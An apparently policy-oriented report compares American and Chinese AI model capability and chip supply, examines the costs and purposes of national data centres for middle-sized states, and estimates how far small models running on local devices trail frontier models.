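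Electricity is the one input China has in abundance. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China's expansion of power generation could help narrow the gap. Cheap power makes it affordable to run older Ascend chips, which Cunningham estimates use about three times as much energy per token as the 950DT. But more electricity doesn't make up for a shortage of memory. Electricity will become a larger advantage if American companies run short of it, or once China can make enough chips to use what it has.

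The government's "East Data, West Compute" programme moves data processing from crowded eastern cities to western and northern regions with cheaper land and energy, including Inner Mongolia. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 633 large data centres by 2023. Coordination among chip designers has been harder. Cambricon, Biren, Iluvatar and others use different software and connections, so a developer cannot easily combine their products to train one model. These chips can still run experiments and serve customers, which leaves the large Ascend clusters free for training.

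### How far behind are Chinese models?

In the spring and summer of 2026, China seemed to have almost caught up. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported a 2.7 percent gap between the best American and Chinese models, although private investment in AI was 23 times higher in the United States. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's June figure of 6 percent. In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent.

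Percentages like these can hide a lot. When both models answer nearly every question correctly, the better one has no room to show its lead. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, five of which appear here:

| Test | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
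| Abstract puzzles, mostly unpublished | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, unpublished | 78% | 44% |
| Cybersecurity challenges | 71% | 32% |

CAISI combined the results into a single score and compared it with those of earlier American models. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. It matched models only about two months old on the tests DeepSeek chose. CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the result, but it chose its tests in advance and used DeepSeek's recommended settings. Developers can also tune a model to public tests, so the unpublished ones deserve more weight.

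Other estimates in months are similar. Epoch AI's capabilities index gives an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The gap between the best open-weight and closed models averaged four months in early 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 then revived the debate. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published. A joint assessment by the American and British governments put Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

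The gap appears to have widened since. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put it at up to nine months. On 8 December, *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, reported that no Chinese model remained in the top ten ranked by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 points and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 18 points, compared with 4 in January. Part of the change is because Artificial Analysis has since given more weight to unpublished questions and long tasks. But in the latest month or so, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

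Chinese models have also lost much of their price advantage, according to Huxiu. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 points at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while the Chinese model GLM-5.4 scored 42 points at $5.08. As recently as April, CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests.

A lag of about seven to nine months fits most of the evidence for late 2026. Some advice to smaller states relies on an estimate of three to six months, which now looks optimistic.

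### Do export controls slow China or make it self-reliant?

Supporters of export controls rely mainly on evidence about hardware. Huawei's newest chip has half the arithmetic speed of one that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI attributes this to weak fabrication and scarce memory, both of which it traces largely to the controls. McGuire argues that China is becoming more reliant on American technology, since its best model apparently needed American chips and models. He wants Washington to cut off China's remaining access to compute.

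Critics of the export controls point to what Chinese companies have achieved under them. Meituan trained a very large model on domestic chips, and developers now adapt their software to Huawei's Ascend chips, which gives the company the kind of feedback from demanding customers that helped Nvidia. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* predicts that the changes will help move the centre of AI development towards China. Cunningham concludes that the controls raise costs and slow developers down, but increasingly affect how they build models rather than whether they can. A Huawei executive said in 2025 that domestic firms had largely overcome the American curbs. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has warned against underestimating Huawei, though his company would gain from looser rules.

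These two views conflict less than they seem to, because China can make a growing share of its own chips and still fall further behind in total compute. The controls may therefore be working even as domestic production grows, though a large chip gap now doesn't show that they will still work in 2035.

Much of the pre-2026 evidence for self-reliance is also weak, because Huawei's production depended on dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Stockpiles of these parts delayed the effect of the controls. Once they run out, Huawei's output will be much better evidence of how self-reliant China is. If Huawei makes only about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, as Epoch AI's model implies it would using only Chinese memory, the controls will have held it back severely. If it makes several million without smuggled parts, the case for self-reliance will be much stronger.

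It is hard to say whether the controls caused any domestic progress that follows, because China was building up its chip industry for years before the current AI boom. Some recent investment does seem to be going into equipment the rules don't cover. Most of the machines that bond stacked chips together are outside the controls, and China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of them, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Huawei might have had less reason to attempt LogicFolding if it could have bought the best lithography machines, but it would also have had better chips in the meantime.

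A frontier model pre-trained entirely on Chinese chips would be stronger evidence than LongCat, especially if the developer published how long the run took. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model like Kimi K3 in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146, while the same number of GB300s might need five days. Including the experiments before the final run, a developer would need the Ascend cluster for much of a year.

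Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicted that Chinese developers would keep preferring Western chips for training when they could get both kinds, and DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important runs. If they moved those runs to Huawei's Ascend chips while Nvidia chips were available, it would show that Huawei had become a competitor and not only a fallback.

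The gap between American and Chinese models in 2027 will be harder to interpret. Washington has restricted rented compute at about the same time as American companies have made distillation more difficult, so either change could explain a wider gap. American laboratories are also using AI to speed up their own research. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent. If using AI this way gives the leaders an advantage that grows with the compute they own, China could fall further behind even without new controls.

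## What do national data centres buy a middle-sized state?

The governments of several middle-sized states want large data centres on their own soil. They hope to gain tax revenue, some influence over AI, and a service that no foreign government can switch off. Most of the capacity they have announced isn't running yet.

### Announced and working capacity

The most ambitious programme is in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In May 2025, the Emirati and American presidents unveiled a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a first phase of one gigawatt, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, the UAE's national AI company, leads the project with American partners. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that by December 2026, G42's subsidiary Khazna had finished two buildings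 with room for 200 megawatts of computing and was starting to commission them. Those buildings account for 4 percent of the campus's planned capacity. Khazna was also about to hand over a separate 100-megawatt site in Ajman, according to MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026).

OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, uses a little over 200 megawatts to run about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a report by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). If the first two Emirati buildings held the same equipment, they would have about 230,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 0.4 percent of the compute the world is likely to have at the end of 2026.

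The rest of the campus may differ considerably from the original plan. In March 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states and damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. A month later, its armed forces named the Abu Dhabi site as a target in a video. The UAE now plans to replace the single campus with smaller sites around the country, according to a Reuters report based on six unnamed people and relayed in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). Planners are discussing underground halls, blast-resistant concrete and air defences. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan, or how it would affect the cost and schedule. Power is another constraint, because the full campus could use up to a quarter as much electricity as the whole country does now, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

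The European Union is at a much earlier stage. In July 2026, it opened bidding for up to seven AI "gigafactories", large computing sites for training and running advanced models. The EU and its member states aim to provide just over €10 billion of the planned €30 billion and hope to attract the other €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion was committed when bidding opened and that the chips will be American. Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain are backing the largest sites, according to *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026).

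The European Commission wants the seven AI gigafactories to be running by mid-2028 (Andrei Stan, *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație*, 2026). An earlier version of the plan gave each site about 100,000 chips. If all seven reached that size with chips like Nvidia's B200, together they would have about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. At its recent rate of growth, the world total would be more than 200 million by then, so the gigafactories' share would be under 1 percent. Chips three times as powerful would raise it to about 2 percent.

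France has its own programme alongside the EU's. Its government has announced €109 billion of investment commitments in AI, and has prepared twelve data-centre sites by settling land permits in advance. One of the largest projects is a joint venture with the UAE, worth more than $30 billion and backed by the Emirati investment fund MGX, so France would host this compute without fully owning it.

South Korea's plans are large but so far mostly unrealised. Nvidia announced in October 2025 that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the country's government and companies, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues knew of no major AI cluster operating there in mid-2026. A proposed three-gigawatt data centre is further off.

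Britain has a small amount of public compute. Isambard-AI, a research supercomputer at the University of Bristol, has had 5,448 Nvidia chips since 2025. For larger commercial sites, the government has created "AI Growth Zones" with discounted electricity, faster planning approval and quicker grid connections. American companies will still operate or use much of what gets built. In December 2024, Canada's government announced C$2 billion for compute over five years, divided between private data centres, public supercomputers and help for users. If it had spent it all on one site, with four-fifths going to computing equipment, it could have bought about 33,000 H100s at their launch price.

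### Carnegie's model: what a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to find out why companies choose some countries over others. It estimates the value to a hyperscaler of a new 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. The data centre uses Nvidia's GB200 chips, which are rented out at $10 an hour and busy 70 percent of the time. The model adds up construction costs, running costs, taxes and revenue over 12 years, plus a value for the business at the end. For each country, it averages the case where the site waits for a grid connection and the case where it starts with its own gas turbines.

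In the United States, such a site is worth about $10 billion. The researchers then changed one assumption at a time.

| Change | Loss in value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | 877 |
| Opening one year late | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| Opening six months late | 353 |
| Typical state tax incentives disappear | 338 |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% passed on to the buyer | 172 |
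| Extra cooling in a hot climate | 60 |

A company would therefore do better to pay twice the American price for electricity than to wait a year for a cheaper supply. At full capacity, the site earns almost $200 million a month, so a year's delay postpones more than $2 billion of revenue. The company loses less than that because it still collects the money later and can put off buying the chips, which usually arrive near the end of construction.

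Electricity matters less than one might expect because computing equipment costs so much. Chips, servers and networking make up 70 to 80 percent of the cost of building an AI data centre, and they cost about the same everywhere. Electricity costs less than 5 percent of revenue in the model's American case.

The countries differ much more in speed. The estimated time from project approval to first operation is 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Most of the others take two to three years. These figures exclude choosing the site, getting permits and the year or so it takes to reach full capacity. A Korean data centre would take more than four years from approval to full operation.

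The UAE comes first in the resulting ranking, with a site there worth 3.5 percent more than one in the United States, which comes second. Finland and Canada follow, helped by cheap power and cool weather, and Germany comes last. Small changes in timing can reorder the list. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth.

#### How far to trust the ranking

The baseline leaves out the war in the Gulf, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues treat separately. In their short-war case, construction takes six months longer, and the Emirati site is worth 1.7 percent less than the American one. In a prolonged war, with a year's delay and higher costs, the UAE falls to sixth place, 7.8 percent behind the United States. Even the prolonged case may be too optimistic. It assumes that war insurance costs 1 percent of the investment each year, while one estimate they cite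 put the rate at $5 million for $100 million of cover. Neither case includes the cost of moving a data centre underground.

The value of speed is also less certain than it appears in the table. The consultancy CRA (2025) calculated that a hyperscaler would pay almost 25 percent more for energy to open a year sooner, far less than the doubling in Carnegie's estimate. CRA assumed a building cost of $12 million per megawatt and about $1 million a year to keep the technology current. Those figures fit an ordinary data centre better than one full of AI chips, since a megawatt of H100s alone would have cost about $27 million at launch. Carnegie's estimate is therefore more plausible for AI, if the chips earn what Carnegie assumes.

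That condition matters a lot, because a 5 percent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 percent to the value of the site, more than twice the UAE's whole advantage over the United States. Differences between countries are small compared with uncertainty about the price of compute. A government could shorten its queues and attract a data centre that still lost money if demand was lower than expected.

The model also measures the return to a company, not the benefit to the host country. If a foreign owner takes the profit, the host mainly gains taxes, some jobs and whatever influence it has over the site. But delay may harm a government more than it harms the company, because a late site makes up a smaller share of the world's growing compute unless its owner uses the extra year to buy better chips.

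Phillips-Robins and colleagues think governments should stop subsidising electricity for data centres, since a project that gets online quickly will be profitable without help. They would prefer governments to give faster approval to developers who pay for new power supply or agree to cut their demand when the grid is under strain. According to the International Energy Agency, the United States and the EU could have room for about 110 gigawatts of new data centres if those centres reduced their use of the grid 1 percent of the time. Charging developers for a place in the queue would also help. People in the industry told the researchers that two-thirds of data-centre power requests are dropped when someone has to pay for them.

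### The World Bank's model: why cheap power isn't enough

Some governments hope to sell compute abroad, as others sell oil or gas. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank working paper, examines whether cheap electricity gives them a realistic chance. Its model covers 85 countries. As in standard trade theory, each buyer chooses the cheapest supplier after trade costs, and no country can sell more than its capacity.

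The model has two trade costs. One is latency, the delay while data travels between the user and the data centre. It raises the cost of inference for distant customers but doesn't affect training, which can take place anywhere. The other is a "sovereignty premium", an extra cost that reflects how little the buyer's country trusts the seller's. A hospital worried about a foreign government reading its records, for example, would need a large discount to use that country's data centres.

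Lokshin finds that hardware accounts for about 90 percent of the cost of producing compute. Since chips cost roughly the same everywhere, production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent between countries. Even mild distrust of foreign providers can therefore outweigh the savings from buying abroad. If an hour of compute costs $1.00 at home and $0.88 abroad, a state that adds a 14 percent "sovereignty premium" to the foreign price, to account for its distrust, would value the foreign hour at just over $1.00 and have no reason to buy it.

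Several developing countries are among the cheapest producers in the model, but they lose nearly all of their potential exports to rich countries once Lokshin adds the premium. Investment so far fits this pattern. Kyrgyzstan could produce compute more cheaply than any other country in the study, yet it has only five megawatts of data centres. Malaysia, India and Brazil have middling costs but attract far more foreign investment.

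Financing costs can also matter more than electricity costs. If a local operator has to pay 10 percentage points more for capital than a large American company, each chip costs an extra $0.29 an hour to run. That is about four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers. For a site with 100,000 chips in constant use, it comes to about $250 million a year.

The cost result is more secure than the result about trust, because hardware prices are observable and a sovereignty premium is hard to measure. Some other inputs are also rough. Lokshin's *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026) lists national data-centre capacity and power-grid reliability among Lokshin's own estimates. But the central conclusion doesn't need a precise premium, because costs are so close that even modest distrust can decide where buyers go. A second World Bank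 paper, *The Economics of Cloud Infrastructure* (Charlita De Freitas, Kerf and colleagues, 2026), also finds that institutions, policy and risk shape trade in cloud services alongside cost advantages.

The two models emphasise different factors because they cover different sellers. Carnegie's data centre belongs to a rich company that can finance it from its own cash, and most of the ten countries are American allies. Trust and credit are rarely a problem there, so the countries differ mainly in how quickly they can build. Many of Lokshin's countries lack both trust and credit. Britain, France, South Korea and Canada have more to gain from faster grid connections than from further efforts to look trustworthy. The UAE already builds quickly and now has to persuade customers that their data and equipment will be safe. In both models, cheap power alone is a weak reason to build.

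### How much compute is worth having?

Both models are about where data centres make money, but a government also has to decide why it wants one. *Datacenter Delusions*, Anton Leicht's 2025 essay on AI policy, sets out four thresholds at which domestic compute starts to serve a clear purpose.

At the lowest level, a state has enough compute to run sensitive services at home. These services might handle military secrets or medical records, control a power grid, or need faster responses than a distant data centre can provide. They require relatively few chips, but those chips need strong protection against spies and saboteurs.

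A country could instead aim to run all the AI its people and businesses use in domestic data centres. Leicht compares this to energy independence, except that a country can't stockpile AI output as it stores gas for the winter. If a foreign supplier cuts off access, the effect is immediate. Running everything domestically would be expensive, and the government might have to subsidise domestic services or require companies to use them. The country would also still depend on imports for new chips and usually for new models.

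The third threshold is training specialised models. A defence ministry may not want outsiders to know how its systems make decisions, and a manufacturer may want to train on confidential data. Many middle-sized states could train such models. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico, found that every training set-up it considered would need well under 50,000 chips. It concluded that hardware efficiency and, for larger clusters, the electricity grid limited training more than US export controls did. This conclusion has been less true of Brazil since the US licence requirement of November 2026.

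Training frontier models is the highest threshold, and it is out of reach for nearly everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites projections that training a single frontier model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion in late 2027. Older models are much cheaper to replicate. One that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would have cost less than $10 million to replicate in 2026, so a determined state "can always build last year's model". It's less clear why a state would want to do this when it can download an open-weight model, unless it needs control over the training data.

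#### Becoming an "AI oil state"

Beyond these domestic aims, Leicht considers whether a country could sell so much compute that others came to depend on it. A major oil exporter in the 2010s controlled about 5 percent of world production. The same share of compute at the end of 2026 would be 2.5 to 3 million H100-equivalents. In 2025, Leicht thought the UAE might reach 2 million by the end of 2026 in the best case. The first two buildings in Abu Dhabi would hold little more than a tenth of that number. The UAE has other data centres, but the best case clearly hasn't happened.

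Phillips-Robins and colleagues also compare large compute hosts to members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. They argue that even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute would give a country leverage if it could credibly take the chips offline. The comparison is weakened by the fact that a data centre, unlike an oil well, needs new chips every few years. A host that seized or switched off American chips would probably receive no more of them. Leicht calls this strategic suicide in normal times and sees it as an option only in a serious crisis between the United States and China.

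Leicht mainly criticises countries that aim for none of these thresholds. When he wrote, most national projects were planned at 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, with no stated choice between secure government services, general inference and training. These uses need different chips and buildings, so a data centre designed without a specific use in mind may not serve any of them well. Its owner could still rent out the chips, but would have to compete with American hyperscalers that have lower costs.

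### An estimate for 50 million people

Leicht doesn't put numbers on the inference thresholds, but a rough calculation can. Take a country of 50 million people, about the size of South Korea, and suppose that each person uses 20,000 tokens a day. That is perhaps 15,000 English words, including the text the model reads. The country then needs a trillion tokens a day:

50,000,000 × 20,000 = 10^12

A model performs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses, a multiplication and an addition. With 100 billion active parameters, that makes 2 × 10^11 operations per token. At a trillion tokens a day, the total is 2 × 10^23 operations a day, or about 2.3 × 10^18 a second.

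An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they reach 30 percent of this speed:

2.3 × 10^18 ÷ (0.3 × 10^15) ≈ 7,700 chips

The answer depends heavily on how people use AI. Späth's comparison of the Maven military system with civilian users implies that a heavy user uses about 250,000 tokens a day. Software agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, could use more. The table assumes a million tokens per person for agents, which is 50 times the first estimate. Its costs cover only the chips, at the H100's launch price, and its power figures cover the servers but not their cooling.

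| Use | Tokens per person per day | H100s needed | Cost of chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million officials, heavy use | 250,000 | 1,900 | $66 million | 2 MW |
| 50 million people, light use | 20,000 | 7,700 | $260 million | 10 MW |
| 50 million people, heavy use | 250,000 | 96,000 | $3.3 billion | 120 MW |
| 50 million people with agents | 1,000,000 | 390,000 | $13 billion | 480 MW |

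These figures are averages over a whole day. If demand in the busiest hour were three times the average, the 7,700 chips would become about 23,000, although some work could wait until night. Utilisation could also be well below 30 percent, since a chip generating text is often slowed by its memory, and that would raise the number further. On the other hand, running the model on 8-bit numbers could nearly halve the number of chips, as could using a model like Meituan's LongCat 2.0, which has only 48 billion active parameters. Newer chips would also do the work for less money and power.

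Even with a wide margin of error, a middle-sized state could meet the lower thresholds cheaply and without a gigawatt campus. A government could give a million officials a private AI service with fewer chips than Isambard-AI has. The chips for light use by the whole population would cost about $5 per person.

A country would need 390,000 H100s to run AI agents for its whole population, which falls within the range that Leicht criticises as too large for a modest aim and too small for an ambitious one. The plans he had in mind might therefore turn out to be about the right size for agents, even if nobody chose it for that reason. If the chips lasted three to six years, replacing them at the same price would cost $2.2 billion to $4.4 billion a year, or $44 to $87 per person. A government that commits to this before agents are widely used risks its citizens preferring a better foreign service.

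A government can reduce the risk of misjudging demand by building in stages, but each stage takes time. If a Korean data centre needs more than four years from approval to full operation, the government has to guess today how much AI people will use around 2031. It could secure land, permits and grid connections early, and wait until demand is clearer to buy the chips, which are the most expensive part and arrive last.

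### Who gains from "sovereign AI"?

Nvidia created the label "sovereign AI" and has published a series of playbooks for individual countries, according to the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *Sovereignty Gap in Compute* (2026). "Sovereignty" now appears in AI policies in the European Union, Singapore and Africa (Yew and Creasey, 2026). Critics suspect that the idea's main effect is to get governments to buy more chips.

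The costs partly support this suspicion. If 70 to 80 percent of the gigafactories' €30 billion went on computing equipment, much of that €21 billion to €24 billion would go to Nvidia and its suppliers. Europe would keep most of the spending on buildings and power. South Korea is better placed, because its companies make the memory in many of the chips it imports.

It is often unclear what buyers get in return. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure could find no standard way to classify the kinds of sovereignty on offer, so a customer may not know which ones it is paying for. The standard for calling a project "sovereign" can also be low. In *The Future of AI Export Deals*, Leicht says that OpenAI can use the word for its international Stargate projects because they give a country more control than an ordinary ChatGPT subscription does. Leicht also notes that sellers want to make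 it hard for customers to switch, which works against the independence they advertise.

A deal that profits the seller can still benefit the buyer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a government has more power over a company with expensive equipment on its territory than over one that serves it from another continent. It can tax the company, inspect the site, and require it to keep certain data in the country or work with local partners. They favour closer ties between allies and the American technology industry, and one of them advised the US Commerce Secretary until 2025, but this point holds regardless of who makes it. Local data centres can also bring growth and jobs if there is enough local demand and affordable energy, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025).

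The protection national data centres offer depends on the threat. A domestic operator with downloaded open-weight models could keep a service going through a cut-off like the one in June 2026, but not through a long ban on new chips. Compute at home may be less secure against an Iranian missile than compute in a distant ally's territory.

A small, well-protected cluster under domestic control guards against the most serious of these risks and costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A state that spends billions more needs to justify it by commercial returns or a definite plan to use the chips. Most of the programmes announced so far show a desire for compute more clearly than they show either of these.

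## How far can small models on local devices replace large data centres?

A state could also try to reduce its need for data-centre chips through edge deployment, which means running AI on phones, laptops, machines, vehicles or small local servers. The model must be small enough to run on the device, but once a user has downloaded it, no foreign company or government can switch it off. It can also work without an internet connection and keep sensitive data on the device.

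### Using AI instead of racing to build it

India's finance ministry has recommended something close to this strategy. In January 2026, its annual Economic Survey advised India to stay out of the race to build frontier models. The Week's *Economic Survey 2025–26* reports that the ministry considered the American approach, with its large data centres and heavy private spending, too costly and inefficient for India. It preferred practical uses of AI, such as spotting crop diseases, helping doctors in district hospitals read X-rays and cutting waste in supply chains, none of which depends on a frontier model.

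The ministry also saw an advantage in starting late. It argued that early adopters had committed to energy-intensive systems and growing financial obligations with no clear source of revenue, while India could choose more efficient systems, including models built for particular sectors. Outlook Business' *Late Entry An Edge, India Can Chase Inclusive, Resource-Efficient AI Path* also quotes the ministry's warning against simply buying foreign AI, that "passive consumption is the riskiest position of all". The ministry saw some value in India's current attempts to build large models, because engineers learn from them.

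Small models on local devices would suit this plan because rural clinics may have poor connections and India has 1.4 billion people to serve. Even light use of AI by that many people would need about 215,000 H100s, using the same method as the earlier estimate for a country of 50 million.

Other Indian policies instead support large models and data centres. In March 2024, the government approved the IndiaAI Mission, a public programme with a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years. The programme subsidises access to chips for researchers and start-ups, with about 38,000 chips lined up by late 2025, and supports Indian companies that train their own large models. Three days after the Economic Survey came out, the 2026 budget proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that use Indian data centres to sell cloud services abroad.

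The public chips are compatible with the ministry's advice, because developers need a cluster to train and adapt small models. The tax holiday is harder to reconcile with that advice because it attracts the energy-intensive data centres that the ministry warned about, although foreign companies will carry most of the financial risk. It also gives up some of the tax revenue that is usually one of a host country's main gains, and does not guarantee Indian users any of the compute.

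*Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary by three outside contributors to the British defence think tank RUSI, makes a similar case for Britain and Canada. They argue that using AI on a large scale often matters at least as much as having a slightly more powerful model. They think a model nearly as capable as the best is good enough for most work in manufacturing, healthcare and shipping, if people integrate it properly. They admit that both countries have often struggled to do this.

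Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, also want middle-sized states to compete in using AI, but they mean frontier AI rather than small models. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, recommends importing it from the United States. The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) rejects this approach in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*. She attacks the idea that frontier models are "core to all value" and warns that closer integration with American laboratories would deepen Europe's dependence. Much of this disagreement depends on how much better a frontier model is at the work a country needs done.

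### What fits on a device

A model's parameters have to be in memory while it runs. Developers often release models with 16 bits for each parameter, so 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes (GB), more than most phones have. Quantisation stores the parameters in fewer bits, much as rounding shortens a decimal. The memory needed, in bytes, is:

parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 4 bits, 8 billion parameters take up 4 GB, which fits on a good phone.

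Memory also limits speed, because the processor has to read every parameter it uses each time it generates a token. The maximum number of tokens per second is therefore:

memory bandwidth ÷ data read per token

A device whose memory delivers 100 GB a second can read a 4 GB model 25 times a second. It has to read the whole model for each token, so it can generate at most 25 tokens a second. That is still several times faster than most people read.

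Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, need a lot of memory but run faster than other models of the same size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion for each token. It generates 40 to 60 tokens a second on a top Apple laptop from 2024, while a model that uses all of its 70 billion parameters generates 8 to 12.

These figures come from *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face about the best open-weight models that run on the most expensive MacBook Pro. Its scores are from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests.

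| Model | Total parameters (billion) | Used per token (billion) | Memory on the laptop | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 | 70 | about 40 GB | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 117 | 5.1 | 63 GB | 33 |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 31 | 31 | 17 GB | 39 |
| Qwen3.6 27B (2026) | 27 | 27 | 15 GB | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (2026) | 284 | 13 | 81 GB | 47 |

Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best score on such a laptop rose from 10 to 47. The laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB and its bandwidth grew by only about half, so nearly all of the improvement came from better models. A country that had bought these laptops in 2024 could have upgraded them by downloading newer models.

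The scores are slightly too high for local devices, because Artificial Analysis tests full-precision models on servers. Quantising a model to 4 bits typically lowers its score by 1 to 3 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash probably loses a little more, because most of its parameters have to be compressed to about 2 bits each for the model to fit. Artificial Analysis has also changed its index since May, so these scores are not comparable with the December scores for Chinese and American models.

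The largest open-weight models are too large for ordinary computers. A trillion parameters need about 500 GB of memory at 4 bits each. *React-ing to Grace Hopper 200* (2026) finds that two linked Mac Studio desktops with 512 GB between them, which cost about 22,000 Australian dollars, can only just hold the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5 at 3 bits. At exactly 3 bits each, the parameters would take up only 375 GB, but quantised files often keep some of them at higher precision, and a running model also needs memory for the text it is working on. For half the price, a single Mac Studio could run MiniMax M2.5, a smaller model with the same reported score on a coding test.

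Manufacturers have started to design computers for running AI models locally. Ackerman (2026), in *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here*, describes new desktops and laptops with Nvidia and AMD chips and up to 128 GB of memory. He cautions that running anything close to a frontier model still takes specialised hardware or a lot of very expensive memory. A clinic or small office may therefore be better off with one shared machine than a powerful computer for each person.

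Data centres also use their memory more efficiently. A server with 50 users can read a model's parameters once to generate a token for each user, whereas a phone reads all 4 GB to generate one token for one person. Running models on local devices is economical mainly when people already own the devices, which would otherwise be idle for most of the day.

### How far these models trail the frontier

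In August 2025, the best models that could run on a single gaming graphics chip were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI. The chip, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost less than $2,500. The lag depended on the test:

| Test | Lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6 months |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 7 months |
| Questions from many academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 7 months |
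| People's votes between two models' answers (LMArena) | 12 months |

Epoch AI warns that the lag may be longer in everyday use, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. The rows are consistent with this, since the lag was longest when people judged the answers to their own questions, which developers can't prepare for as easily as a fixed exam.

More recent comparisons cover open-weight models of any size, including those too large for a device. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the average lag on Epoch AI's capabilities index had grown from three months to four since October 2025. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, measured how long open models took to match each score a closed model had reached on 17 tests. The gap was 4 to 6 months on public tests and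 8 to 10 months on private ones, and it had been growing since January 2025. Part of the gap on private tests may be an artefact, because testers often run open models through outside companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse.

Models that fit on a device can't be ahead of the best open models, and they are usually some way behind. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B and GPT-5 two days apart, and they scored 141 and 150 on Epoch AI's index. That 9-point gap is slightly larger than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which was released eight months later. If the best open models now trail by 8 to 10 months on private tests, a lag of about a year is a reasonable guess for the best models on consumer hardware, though nobody seems to have measured it since 2025.

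#### Everyday questions and narrow tasks

A year's lag matters little for many everyday uses. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) tested over 20 models that can run locally on more than a million queries and found that they could answer 88.7 percent of one-off chatbot questions. *From Minions to OpenJarvis* (2026), by Hazy Research, the Stanford group behind the study, reports that the best local answer won 23.2 percent of comparisons with frontier models in 2023 and 71.3 percent in 2025.

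Local models answered over 90 percent of creative queries but only about 68 percent of those in highly technical fields, according to *Intelligence per Watt*, Graphcore Research's summary of the study. The win rate is also optimistic for a single device, because it uses the best of many local models for each question. To match it, a user would need several models and a reliable way to choose between them.

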